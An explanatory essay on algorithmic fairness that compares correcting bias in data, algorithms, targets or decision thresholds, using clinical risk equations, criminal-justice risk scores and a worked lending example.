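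Doctors estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. A 2009 equation also used age, sex and race, and raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. Patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute. If two patients had the same creatinine, age and sex, the equation could give 19 for a patient who wasn't Black and 22 for a Black patient, who couldn't start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

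In a 2021 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lesley Inker and colleagues compared several equations with direct measurements of filtration. The table gives the median error in millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the race term struck out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
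| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term gave Black patients the same estimate as otherwise similar patients, so all the resulting error fell on them. Refitting the equation without race spread the error over both groups, just as leaving out G puts the lender's scores between the two groups' true rates. With both versions, accuracy differed more between the groups than it had with the old equation. But the old equation erred in the direction that delayed care for Black patients, and many doctors also objected to treating race as a biological measurement.

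A low estimate of kidney function also has drawbacks, because it can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or turn down a willing kidney donor. Even so, the two main American kidney organisations recommended the new equation in 2021. Since 2023, transplant hospitals have also had to correct the waiting times of Black candidates delayed by equations that included race.

Inker and colleagues found that adding another variable, the blood level of cystatin C, made the equation without race more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups. The choice between keeping and deleting race had been difficult partly because creatinine alone was an inadequate measurement.

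### When family histories go unrecorded

Including race can also help a model account for poor records. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the American South, aged 40 to 74, who had never had colorectal cancer. Doctors often screen people earlier or more frequently if a close relative has had it. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported such a relative, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). Black participants were also less likely to know their family history.

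The researchers fitted one model without race and another that included race and allowed family history to have a different weight for each group. An odds ratio of 1.80 means that people with a family history have 1.80 times the odds of developing the cancer.

| Model | Family history, white participants | Family history, Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Without race | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| With race | 1.80 | 1.02 |

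The model without race gave family history the same intermediate weight for everyone, which suited neither group. It underestimated risk for Black participants with no recorded family history and for Black participants overall. Pope and Sydnor's method would not fix this, because it also gives family history a single weight and does not use race when making the prediction. Here the prediction has to depend on race, since a blank entry means something different when the clinician may not have asked.

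When race was added to the model, Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. If doctors used the model to decide whom to screen, removing race would therefore lead them to screen fewer Black patients. Adding race only slightly improved the model's ability to rank Black participants by risk, from 0.608 to 0.611 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

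Poor records probably explain only part of the shift. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants. If an unrecorded family history multiplies the odds by 1.80, nearly half of those Black participants would need to have one for poor records alone to explain the difference. Zink and colleagues accept that access to care, screening and environment also contribute, though their results held when they controlled for income, education and insurance.

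They also warn that adding race can make a model worse if it causes overfitting or the label is biased. For instance, a hospital that predicted cost instead of illness could use race to predict even more precisely how little it would spend on Black patients.

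## The case for leaving the prediction alone and changing the decision

Corrections to the data, the algorithm, the target or the variables change the score the lender sees. But the lender decides what to do with the score, and could treat an applicant who scores 0.58 in several ways. Some people therefore argue that a prediction should be as accurate as possible, and that justice concerns how people use it.

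### Prediction as a mirror of the past

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson makes this argument about criminal justice in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial and what sentences to impose. Mayson argues that any prediction assumes the future will resemble the past unless someone intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model will predict more arrests of Black people, and so will a judge who relies on experience. Leaving out variables or adjusting the algorithm can remove the disparity only by making the model worse at predicting arrests.

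The right response depends on why the arrest rates differ. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, arrests are a poor measure of crime. Mayson would then stop predicting arrests, because nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. If the groups do commit some serious crime at different rates, she would keep the prediction and change how the court responds to it.

She accepts some changes to a model. As a public defender in New Orleans, she found that three past arrests meant much less for a Black man than for a white man, because police there routinely arrested Black men for trivial things. A model that included race could account for this difference, and she would allow that because its predictions would be more accurate.

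Mayson opposes adjusting a model to equalise error rates, partly because equal rates can still produce unequal numbers of errors. In juvenile records that Richard Berk analysed, police rearrested 140 of every 1,000 Black juveniles for violent crime and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of those who were not rearrested and missed 80% of those who were, in both groups, it would make 198 errors per 1,000 Black juveniles (86 false alarms and 112 missed rearrests) and 128 per 1,000 white juveniles (96 and 32). Mayson counts the missed crimes as a harm to Black communities, assuming that offenders and victims are usually of the same race.

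Mayson would rather have courts respond to risk with support. She thinks the risk of crime or arrest comes largely from disadvantage, and that detaining people because of that risk makes the disadvantage worse. A court could instead help a high-risk person find housing, work or treatment, or recover a suspended driving licence. A false positive would then give someone help they didn't need. She would still detain the few people who pose an acute threat.

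Mayson's main example is a federal court programme in eastern Pennsylvania for people returning from prison, which admits only those with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not enrol. These figures come from the programme's own annual report, and the two groups may have differed in ways the comparison missed. Mayson also warns that support can disappear in practice, as it tends to under focused deterrence, a policing strategy in which police are supposed to offer high-risk people help as well as threaten them with punishment.

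Prediction errors can still do harm when a model is used to offer support. A hospital programme used predicted cost to select patients for extra care, and the model harmed Black patients by scoring them too low. When places are scarce, a false negative can leave someone without the help they need.

### Fair predictions and fair allocations

*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang 2022) develops this separation of prediction from response into a general theory. It divides a decision system into a model, which estimates a probability, and a decision function, which turns the estimate into an action. Predictions are fair if they contain no systematic errors against a group. Decisions are fair if they would distribute the good in question properly given perfect predictions. The proper distribution depends on the good, since a just way to distribute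 university places may be unjust for prison sentences.

Beigang gives an invented example in which changing the decision would not help. A model predicts crime from neighbourhood alone. It assigns a risk of 0.2 to everyone in one area and 0.8 to everyone in another, and the police monitor anyone above 0.7. There are four white and four non-white people, and two in each group go on to offend, but the average prediction is 0.35 for the white group and 0.65 for the non-white group. One of the white offenders lives in the low-risk area and has the same score as two white neighbours who never offend. The police cannot separate him from those neighbours by moving the threshold, so they need a better model.

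In another example, a university predicts which applicants will succeed, and its predictions are equally accurate for applicants with and without dyslexia. It admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia and one of the four with it. Someone who believes dyslexia should not affect a person's chance of a place will object, and more accurate predictions will not satisfy them. The university could meet the objection by setting a different cut-off for dyslexic applicants.

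Separating predictions from decisions also helps answer the complaint that demographic parity forbids even perfect predictions. Beigang replies that demographic parity makes sense only as a rule for allocating goods. A lender could predict repayment perfectly and still have reasons to allocate its loans on some other basis.

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and offers four principles for allocation: equality, desert, need and efficiency. A bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may be following a sound principle of desert, yet still treat women unfairly because its model underestimates their chance of repaying. If the bank lent according to need instead, it might start with people who had no savings, and it could not identify them even from a perfect prediction of repayment.

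Not everyone accepts this division. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, keep the distinction between prediction and decision but reject the idea of a fair prediction. They argue that fairness concerns consequences for people's lives, which only decisions have. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) rejects the idea that modellers should concentrate on performance and leave social costs to policy-makers. It argues that a model must meet standards of "predictive justice" as well as accuracy, and that engineers are responsible for meeting them. On that view, the lender's engineers could not dismiss a complaint about group B's scores by pointing out that a manager sets the threshold.

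The line between prediction and decision is also hard to draw in practice. When the hospital used a model that predicted costs, it largely decided whom to help before anyone chose a threshold. Beigang can accommodate this case because he treats the choice of what to predict as part of the allocation problem. But then a just allocation may require a new model, and the advice to leave the prediction alone applies only once someone has chosen the right target.

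### A separate threshold for each group

A lender that trusts its model can still change its decisions by setting a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose the thresholds so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The lender needs only the scores, the applicants' groups and a record of past outcomes. According to Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a lender can find suitable thresholds efficiently for essentially any scoring system.

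Suppose that a new model gives the lender's 1,000 past applicants these scores.

| Score | Repaid in group A | Repaid in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | 294 of 330 | 79 of 90 |
| 0.64 | 32 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| 0.58 | 29 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 0.50 or lower | 65 of 170 | 60 of 210 |

With a threshold of 0.60 for everyone, the lender approves 520 people, including 77.6% of the repayers in A but only 55.5% of those in B. If it can afford only 520 loans, it can equalise these rates by raising A's threshold to 0.70 and lowering B's to 0.55.

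| Thresholds | Approved, A and B | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for both groups | 380 and 140 | 77.6% and 55.5% | 30% and 14.5% |
| 0.70 for A, 0.55 for B | 330 and 190 | 70% and 70% | 20% and 25% |

Fifty people in group B gain a loan, including the woman who scored 0.58. Of these, 29 repay and 21 default, and a default may leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have. Fifty people in group A lose a loan that 32 of them would have repaid. Suppose the lender earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £1,500 on a default, which makes 0.60 its break-even score. Its profit then falls 2.4%, from £312,500 to £305,000.

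If the lender had more money to lend, it could leave A's threshold at 0.60 and lower B's further, so nobody would lose a loan. But to reach 77.6% in group B, it would have to lend to people who score 0.50 or lower, who are at least as likely to default as to repay.

Hardt and colleagues tried several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid falling seriously behind on any debt. The table shows the lender's profit under each rule as a share of what it could earn by choosing thresholds only for profit.

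| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under the single threshold, Black people who would not default were much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian people who would not. One threshold per group could not achieve equalized odds, so Hardt and colleagues gave each group two thresholds and approved people who scored between them at random, with a fixed probability. This costs the lender more than equalizing only true positive rates, because it cannot benefit from its more accurate predictions for white borrowers and has to treat every group as if its predictions were as poor as they are for the group it predicts worst.

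Separate thresholds are easy to try, and they did well when Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared them with other corrections in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*.

### Equal scores and unequal treatment

Under the new thresholds, the lender refuses an applicant in group A who scores 0.64 and approves one in group B who scores 0.58. Whether or not the law permits this, many people would consider it unfair to the first applicant, who is more likely to repay.

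Mayson applies the same objection to risk scores. To equalise error rates, a court might have to call white defendants high-risk at a 15% chance of rearrest and Black defendants only at 25%. Someone with a 20% chance would then be high-risk if he was white but not if he was Black. Mayson calls this "race-specific risk sorting". Equalising error rates means comparing people by how they eventually behave, which a court cannot know when it assesses risk. She also cites Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who estimated from the COMPAS records ProPublica used that equalising false positive rates without detaining more people would increase violent crime by 7%.

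Hardt and colleagues defend separate thresholds because they shift the burden of the model's uncertainty from applicants to the lender. If the lender could predict perfectly, every repayer would score 1 and a single threshold would approve them all. Because its predictions are imperfect, the 0.60 threshold refuses 89 of the 200 repayers in group B and 94 of the 420 in group A. Under a single threshold, the lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, since it can refuse most of that group. If it has to approve the same share of repayers in every group, poor predictions cost it money that it could save by collecting better information.

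This reply works better when the lender can make extra loans. With a fixed budget, much of the burden falls on the 32 people in group A who would have repaid and now get nothing, and they can't improve the model. The lender also can't present the new thresholds as correcting an error in the scores, because a score of 0.58 means a 58% chance of repayment in both groups. It has to defend the change as a fairer way to share out loans. Mayson leaves room for this defence, holding that a risk score exists only to report risk but that a system for allocating loans, housing or education may have distributional goals.

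### Faults that remain in the model

If the scores are wrong, separate thresholds leave the error in place for the next user. Suppose the lender's model underestimates repayment in group B and the lender compensates with a lower threshold for that group. A landlord who buys the same scores and refuses every tenant below 0.60 will turn away people whom the lender would have accepted. The landlord may not know that the lender adjusted its threshold.

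People who favour changing the decision can answer that an adjustment made inside the model would also be passed on to the landlord, for whom it might be wrong. A score raised to share out loans more equally no longer measures how likely someone is to pay. Mayson adds that unadjusted scores can help to diagnose injustice. For example, if past arrests predict less about Black defendants than about white ones, this is evidence that police have been arresting Black people too readily, and a city could use it to change its policing. These arguments are convincing for scores that are accurate but reflect unjust conditions. They don't excuse leaving a known error in the model, and Beigang's standard for predictions would require the lender to fix it.

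Wrong labels cause more trouble, because the lender uses them to set the thresholds. Suppose that 60 of the recorded defaulters in group B really repaid, and that all of them scored 0.50 or lower. Group B then contains 260 repayers, of whom the new rule approves 140, so its true positive rate is 54% rather than 70%. The lender would report equal rates while its rule still favoured repayers in group A. The measured rate would still be correct if the errors were random among group B's repayers, as Blum and Stangl assume, but the lender has to check the labels to know whether they were.

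Hardt and colleagues accept much of this. They say that equal rates do not prove that a system is fair, that the recorded outcome may itself be biased, and that a lender should adjust thresholds only when it can no longer invest in better variables and more data.

### Deciding without a model

In August 2018, more than a hundred American civil rights organisations said courts should not use risk assessment tools in decisions about people awaiting trial. Mayson replies that judges would still make predictions without the tools, but less accurately and with less scrutiny. They would rely on much the same facts, including criminal records, and add their own prejudices. Researchers can measure a model's racial disparities and test changes to it, but they can't do the same with a judge's private reasoning. Mayson cites a 2016 review of tools used in probation and parole, which found that structured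 assessments were more accurate than unstructured ones. She concedes that the evidence is not conclusive, since in one study untrained people predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS.

Mayson thinks a court should stop predicting when arrests are a poor guide to crime or when an event is too rare to predict well. In either case, she would not substitute an outcome that is easier to measure or ask a judge to make the same prediction. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which state law required to develop a risk tool, concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores.

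Other critics object to prediction even when it is accurate. Mayson describes the argument that if past oppression produced the difference in risk between groups, the state has no right to detain people because of it. Another argument is that people are free to choose, so nobody should lose their liberty over a crime they have not committed. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that predictions can reinforce themselves, so that their effects on Black communities compound over time, and that the technical appeal of prediction can displace moral ideas of justice. Better data, a constraint, a new target or separate thresholds will not satisfy someone who accepts any of these arguments.

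Mayson's reply about judges is also weaker against these critics, because they object to the judge's prediction as well. They need a way to decide without predicting what each person will do. Harcourt has proposed random selection as a guiding principle for law enforcement, which would spread searches and checks without regard to anyone's supposed risk. Courts could also try cases sooner, which Mayson expects would greatly reduce missed court dates and rearrests before trial, with or without risk scores.

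## Can the fault be divided between data and algorithm, and must it be corrected where it arose?

People who favour a particular correction often argue from where the fault arose. This reasoning rests on two doubtful assumptions, that one can tell how much of a fault came from each place and that a fault should be corrected where it arose. They argue, for example, that if the lender's staff recorded false defaults, the lender should correct its files, and that if the training procedure neglected group B, the lender should change the procedure.

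### Sharing out a shortfall

Yona and colleagues devised Extended Shapley, a way to divide a model's performance between its training data and its learning algorithm. It adapts the Shapley value, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Each contributor's share is the average change in the result when that contributor joins, taken over every possible order of joining. In Extended Shapley, the contributors are the training records and the algorithm. A baseline algorithm fits the model until the algorithm being assessed joins.

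They wanted the division to meet five conditions:

- A record that never affects performance gets nothing, and neither does an algorithm that performs exactly like the baseline on every set of records.
- If performance is the sum of two measures, each share is the sum of the shares under the two measures.
- The shares add up to the algorithm's performance on the full data.
- Two records with the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
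- If switching to the algorithm always has the same effect as adding a certain record, the algorithm and that record get equal shares.

They proved that only one division meets all five. In it, the algorithm's share is

share of A = Σ over subsets S of |S|! (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)! × [v_A(S) − v_B(S)]

Here n is the number of records, and v_A(S) and v_B(S) are the performance of the algorithm and the baseline after training on the subset S. The weights are equivalent to choosing a subset size uniformly at random from 0 to n, then a random subset of that size. The algorithm's share is its average gap from the baseline over such choices, and the rest is the data's share.

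Suppose a lender treats the records from two branches as two blocks of data. It scores two algorithms by how much they improve on guessing, so both score 0 with no data.

| Training data | Baseline | New algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Branch 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

With one block, the average gap is −0.2. The three sizes are weighted equally, so the new algorithm's share is (0 − 0.2 − 0.3) / 3, or about −0.167. The whole shortfall is −0.3, which leaves about −0.133 for the data.

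The data account for part of the shortfall here because the gap is wider with all the records than its average across the possible dataset sizes. If the gap had been 0.3 at every size, the algorithm would have accounted for the whole shortfall, even if half the labels had been false. The data's share therefore depends on how the gap changes as records are added and does not measure their quality.

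Averaging over dataset sizes can also reverse an ordinary comparison of algorithms. Yona and colleagues used British health records to predict three cancers, with logistic regression as the baseline and a random forest as the algorithm. For ovarian cancer, the random forest was less accurate (69.0% against 71.9%) but received a positive share because it did better on smaller sets of records. That matters if a hospital may have to work with fewer patients, but one with all 1,000 records would still choose logistic regression.

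### A test on photographs

Yona and colleagues then applied the method to a model that predicts gender from photographs. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 images, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people, and tested it on 800 of the photographs from *Gender Shades*. Its overall accuracy was 94%, but it was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. They measured performance by "equity", which is 100% minus the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, and compared the model with a hypothetical baseline whose equity is always 100%. They attributed 22.1 points of the model's 22.9-point shortfall from that baseline to the design of the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

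The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. Because the baseline has no disparity on any data, the algorithm's share is the model's average disparity over subsets of all sizes. Those subsets all come from the same 1,000 images, so a random subset will also be about 21% female and 5% Black. The result therefore means that the disparity was nearly as large with fewer images as with all of them. It does not show what would have happened with a balanced set, which was the issue in the dispute over PULSE. Yona and colleagues begin by saying that one could hold the data responsible if more representative data would have improved the model, but they don't apply their formula to such data.

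Their results for individual images suggest that the mix did matter. Images of Black women had the highest values, and images of men tended to make equity worse. The data's small total is the sum of these positive and negative values, so it can be close to zero even if changing the mix would help a lot.

The algorithm's share also includes any effect of data outside the 1,000 images. The logistic regression's input was 128 numbers for each photograph, produced by a neural network already trained on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. If that network had learned to represent Black women's faces poorly, the resulting disparity would appear in every subset of the 1,000 images, and the formula would add it to the algorithm's share.

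The baseline is also a problem. Yona and colleagues give a constant classifier, which has the same answer for every picture, as an example of a classifier that is perfectly equal on any data. A coin toss would be equal in this way, because it is right half the time for everyone, but a classifier that always answered "man" would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, so its equity would be 0%. Compared with that baseline, the logistic regression would get about 78 points of credit instead of 22 points of blame.

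More sensible baselines can change the answer just as much. Suppose another standard algorithm had the same average disparity of 22.1 points but reduced it to 15 when trained on all 1,000 images. The formula would then assign none of the 7.9-point difference to the logistic regression and all of it to the data, although both algorithms had learned from the same images. Yona and colleagues warn that their measure treats equity as desirable regardless of its effect on overall accuracy. They expect the algorithm's share to be smaller under a measure that combined equity and accuracy, if reducing the disparity always lowered accuracy.

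The division gives the specification no share of the fault. Yona and colleagues took the label and the 128 input variables as given, so any fault in those choices is attributed to the data or the algorithm. In the hospital case, a formula that measured performance by errors in predicted cost would have shown almost no disparity to divide. Measuring performance by patients' health would have divided the fault between the records and the fitting, although Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the disparity by changing what the model predicted.

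Someone could also count the specification as a contributor, but it would then need its own baseline, such as a rival target. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) gives a reason to include it. It traces disparity to the task's inherent uncertainty, learning from finite data and the limits of the chosen type of model. Improving the data or the algorithm alone cannot, in general, remove disparity, and learning from finite data can create some even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists.

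### Causes that work only together

A deeper difficulty is that data and algorithms do not have separate effects that can be measured and added up. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives an example of causes that do. If gravity and electricity both act on a particle, a physicist can calculate the force from each and say which contributes more to its acceleration. By contrast, neither training records nor an algorithm can predict anything until the algorithm fits a model to the records.

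Yona and colleagues built an artificial case in which the interaction between data and algorithm is easy to see. A fifth of the training labels are false, but the test labels are correct. The baseline algorithm can only separate cases with a straight line, so it cannot fit the false labels and gets every test case right. The other algorithm is flexible enough to learn the false labels, so it gets 80% right. Either correcting the labels or using the simpler algorithm would remove the whole 20-point shortfall, however the fault is divided between data and algorithm.

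The shares also depend on how the records are grouped, even though the model stays the same. The records in this example come in three kinds, one of which has the false labels, and the flexible algorithm falls short only when it trains on all three kinds together. If each kind is treated as a single block, a subset can contain zero, one, two or three blocks. Only the last of these four sizes produces a gap, so the algorithm's share is a quarter of the shortfall, or five points. If 1,000 individual records are counted instead, nearly every subset contains all three kinds, and the algorithm's share is more than 99%.

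In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that causation does not come in degrees. They accept that one can measure related things, such as how necessary a cause was or how close it came to being sufficient, but these measures can rank causes differently. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire while a careless smoker is nearby. Oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because the smoker might have started the fire anyway. But the lightning came closer to being sufficient, because lightning often leads to a fire, while oxygen is always present and rarely does. They use Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences to argue that no acceptable rule can always combine such rankings into one. On this view, Extended Shapley measures an average gap over subsets, but there is no reason to call that number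 the algorithm's share of the causation.

Other researchers have avoided the division by asking narrower questions. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) measures unfairness in the process that produced the data, without reference to any particular model. A lender could use this to put a margin of error on a disparity in its records, but would still have to find out how much of that disparity a given algorithm would reproduce.

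Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, assess the effects of data and algorithm together. They divide training into stages, each consisting of updates made with certain records and settings, and estimate how the finished model would differ if one stage had not happened. In one test, they trained a model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and looked for the stages that had made it rely on gender. When they retrained the model without the two stages their method identified, it relied on gender less.

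The method works better for later stages than for early ones, because later stages build on the early ones. In another test on the same kind of photographs, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of omitting a stage was 0.55 for the first of three stages and 0.84 for the last. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic tool and warn that skipping a harmful stage may have side effects.

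### Comparing repairs instead of shares

To improve a system, one can measure what each possible repair would achieve without first dividing up the fault. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this for a program that captions photographs. One component listed the objects and actions in a picture, another composed 500 possible captions from the list, and a third chose the best. For one photograph, which contained no blender, the program produced "a blender sitting on top of a cake". The first component had listed a blender with low confidence, the second had composed an absurd sentence about it, and the third had chosen that sentence. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) uses the same caption to illustrate how hard it is to blame any single component.

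Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct the output of one component at a time, then ran the rest of the captioning program as usual. Other people rated the captions before and after. Correcting the list of words improved the captions by 18%, correcting the composed sentences by 3%, and correcting the final choice of caption by 27%. The designers had expected the list of words to matter most. These figures show how much a component could contribute if it performed as well as people do, and engineers may not be able to build one that good. The figures are still more useful for deciding what to work on than dividing the blame would be.

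A lender can run a similar comparison. It could check a sample of group B's recorded defaults, retrain the model with the corrected labels, and compare the result with that of adding a constraint or changing the target, using checked labels to judge all three. The comparison is limited to the alternatives the lender can think of and afford, but those are also the only ones it can choose from.

### Offsetting a fault at another stage

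The most effective repair may be far from where the fault arose, and Danks and London argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that this is acceptable. An organisation may be unable to eliminate a bias that its way of measuring or sampling people introduces into the training data. If it knows the nature of that bias, it can build an opposite bias into the algorithm so that the system as a whole is unbiased. The person who uses the output can also compensate, for example by refusing to act on it alone. Danks and London point out that engineers already deliberately use statistically biased methods to stop a model from fitting random variation in a small sample.

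The condition that the organisation knows the nature of the bias is hard to meet. In the lender's files, 59 of 100 home owners and 141 of 300 renters in group B repaid. Suppose an audit finds that the staff recorded 50 other repayers in group B as defaulters. The files then show only 200 of the group's 250 repayers, or 80%, so the lender divides every score in group B by 0.8. This would be correct if the staff had made their mistakes equally often among owners and renters who repaid, but not if all 50 were renters.

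| Group B | Recorded repayment | True repayment | Score after dividing by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 59% | 59% | 74% |
| Renters | 47% | 64% | 59% |

The lender has the group's average right, at 62.5%, but with a threshold of 60% it will approve the owners and refuse the renters. With the true rates, it would do the opposite. To offset a fault, the lender therefore has to know how the fault is distributed within the group, as well as how large it is and which group it affects.

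Sometimes a fault can be corrected by knowing its kind, without knowing how common it is. Under Blum and Stangl's assumptions, a fairness constraint makes up for false defaults even if nobody has counted them. Zink and colleagues could use race to compensate for missing family histories because they knew which patients later developed cancer. The lender has no such independent record of outcomes, because the false entries are in its record of who defaulted.

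A lender with this much knowledge could often correct its files instead, so Danks and London's argument is strongest for faults that nobody can now correct, such as those in the records of borrowers who can no longer be traced. The argument also applies, though less strongly, when correction is possible but expensive. A lender with 100,000 files would have to check all of them to correct every error, but it could check a few thousand, estimate how often staff misrecord each kind of borrower, and adjust the model accordingly.

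### When the original fault remains

A compensating correction stops working when the original fault changes. Suppose that the mistakes did fall evenly and the lender was right to divide by 0.8. A new manager then stops staff from recording false defaults, and the lender retrains its model on accurate files but keeps the adjustment. Its decisions get worse even though its data has improved, because it will now approve anyone in group B whose chance of repaying is above 48% (0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60).

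Nushi and colleagues saw the same thing in the captioning program. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse, because the second component rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues explain that when engineers have tuned later components to suppress errors from earlier ones, correcting those errors can cause new failures.

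Retraining everything after each repair might not be enough for the lender to avoid this. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines systems in which one model's output is another model's input, and shows that improving the earlier model can make the later one worse even after retraining. For example, a model may become better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which removes the details that a later model needs to tell breeds apart. In other cases, the later model is too simple to use the better input, or has too few training examples to learn how. Wu and colleagues also observed such failures in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

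These results mean that a lender should test its decisions after correcting its files and be ready to remove old adjustments, though they don't show that leaving a fault in place is better. The lender can remove those adjustments only if someone has recorded what they were and why they were made. Engineers who inherit a working system may not know that one of its settings was there to cancel an error.

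Leaving the fault in the files also causes problems outside the model. Like the landlord who bought the lender's scores, anyone who trains another model on the files will inherit the error. The staff have less reason to change how they record late payers if the lender's figures look fair. A woman who repaid her loan still has a default on her file. An adjustment for everyone in group B may get her another loan from this lender, but it doesn't correct the false record or help her with another lender who sees it.

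### Cause, remedy and blame

Much of the disagreement about where to correct a model comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the fault, who is best placed to correct it, and who is to blame for it. LeCun and his critics argued about what had made PULSE produce white faces. But even if StyleGAN's training photographs had been the only cause, the makers of PULSE could still have searched StyleGAN differently or decided not to release the result. Hooker fears that designers will leave data problems to somebody else. They would be right to do so only if the people who caused a problem were the only ones who should deal with it.

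A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flicks a light switch that someone has secretly rigged to set off a bomb. The person caused the explosion but could not reasonably have foreseen it. Likewise, a clerk who recorded late payers as defaulters may have been following a written rule, unaware that another branch gave its customers more time. A manager who ignored complaints about this difference may be more to blame than the clerk, even though the manager never handled the records.

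Blame also need not match the size of the contribution. Baron and colleagues imagine a company that goes bankrupt after one director loses a million dollars through mild negligence, of a kind common among directors, and another loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence. If blame depends on negligence, the second director is more to blame. So even a perfect version of Extended Shapley would not settle who is more to blame. A developer's routine choice of algorithm might account for most of a disparity, while a supplier who knowingly sold unrepresentative photographs as representative accounted for little of it but deserved more of the blame.

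Who should correct a fault depends partly on who can. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) discusses the philosopher David Miller's account of the capacity principle, which assigns the duty to fix a problem according to each person's ability to fix it. On a beach, the strongest swimmer seems to have the greatest duty to save a drowning child. Miller objects that the principle combines how effective a person's help would be with how great a burden helping would be for them, and the most effective person may not be the one with the lightest burden. At the lender, the branch staff could correct the false defaults most accurately, but they might need months to go through the files. The person who built the model could adjust the scores in a day, but less accurately.

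The lender can combine these options. It could adjust the scores while the branch checks its files, remove the adjustment as the corrected records come in, and charge the work to the department whose manager ignored the complaints.

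## How corrections at different points perform in tests and in use

The lender could also choose among these repairs by how well each has worked elsewhere. Researchers have compared many of them on existing records, and setting a separate threshold for each group has usually done at least as well as changing the data or the training. A few organisations have tried one on real people, with more mixed results.

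### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets to find out whether any method beats thresholds. Five of the datasets came from an American census survey, and the models predicted outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The sixth was a much smaller survey of medical care. They combined four ordinary kinds of model with two methods that alter the data and three that alter the training, and trained 50 versions of each combination with different settings. They measured disparity as the largest gap between racial groups in either true or false positive rates.

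They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted only its thresholds. At every level of disparity, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

Earlier comparisons had often favoured the more complicated methods for reasons unrelated to the correction. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until the gap was exactly zero but let a constrained model keep a gap of a few points, which reduces accuracy less. They also applied the methods to different base models, so a new method could look better only because its base model was better.

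Cruz and Hardt dealt with both problems by "unprocessing" every model. Suppose the lender has an ordinary model that is right 75% of the time with a gap of 20 points, and a constrained model that is right 73% of the time with a gap of five. Neither is better on both counts. To unprocess the constrained model, the lender keeps its scores but sets each group's threshold to make as few errors as possible, ignoring the gap. If the model is then right 74% of the time, its scores are less accurate than the ordinary model's, and the lender should expect to do better by adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also five points. If the constrained model is instead right 76% of the time, its training has produced better scores, and the lender should adjust the thresholds on those.

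Something like the second outcome occurred on three of the five census tasks. The most accurate models for predicting commuting times and employment were trained on data from which correlations with race had been removed, and the most accurate model for predicting who would move house came from constrained training. The data and training methods were therefore useful for producing accurate scores, to which thresholds could then be applied. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may explain some of this advantage in accuracy. The two training methods from Agarwal and colleagues took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training, whereas finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

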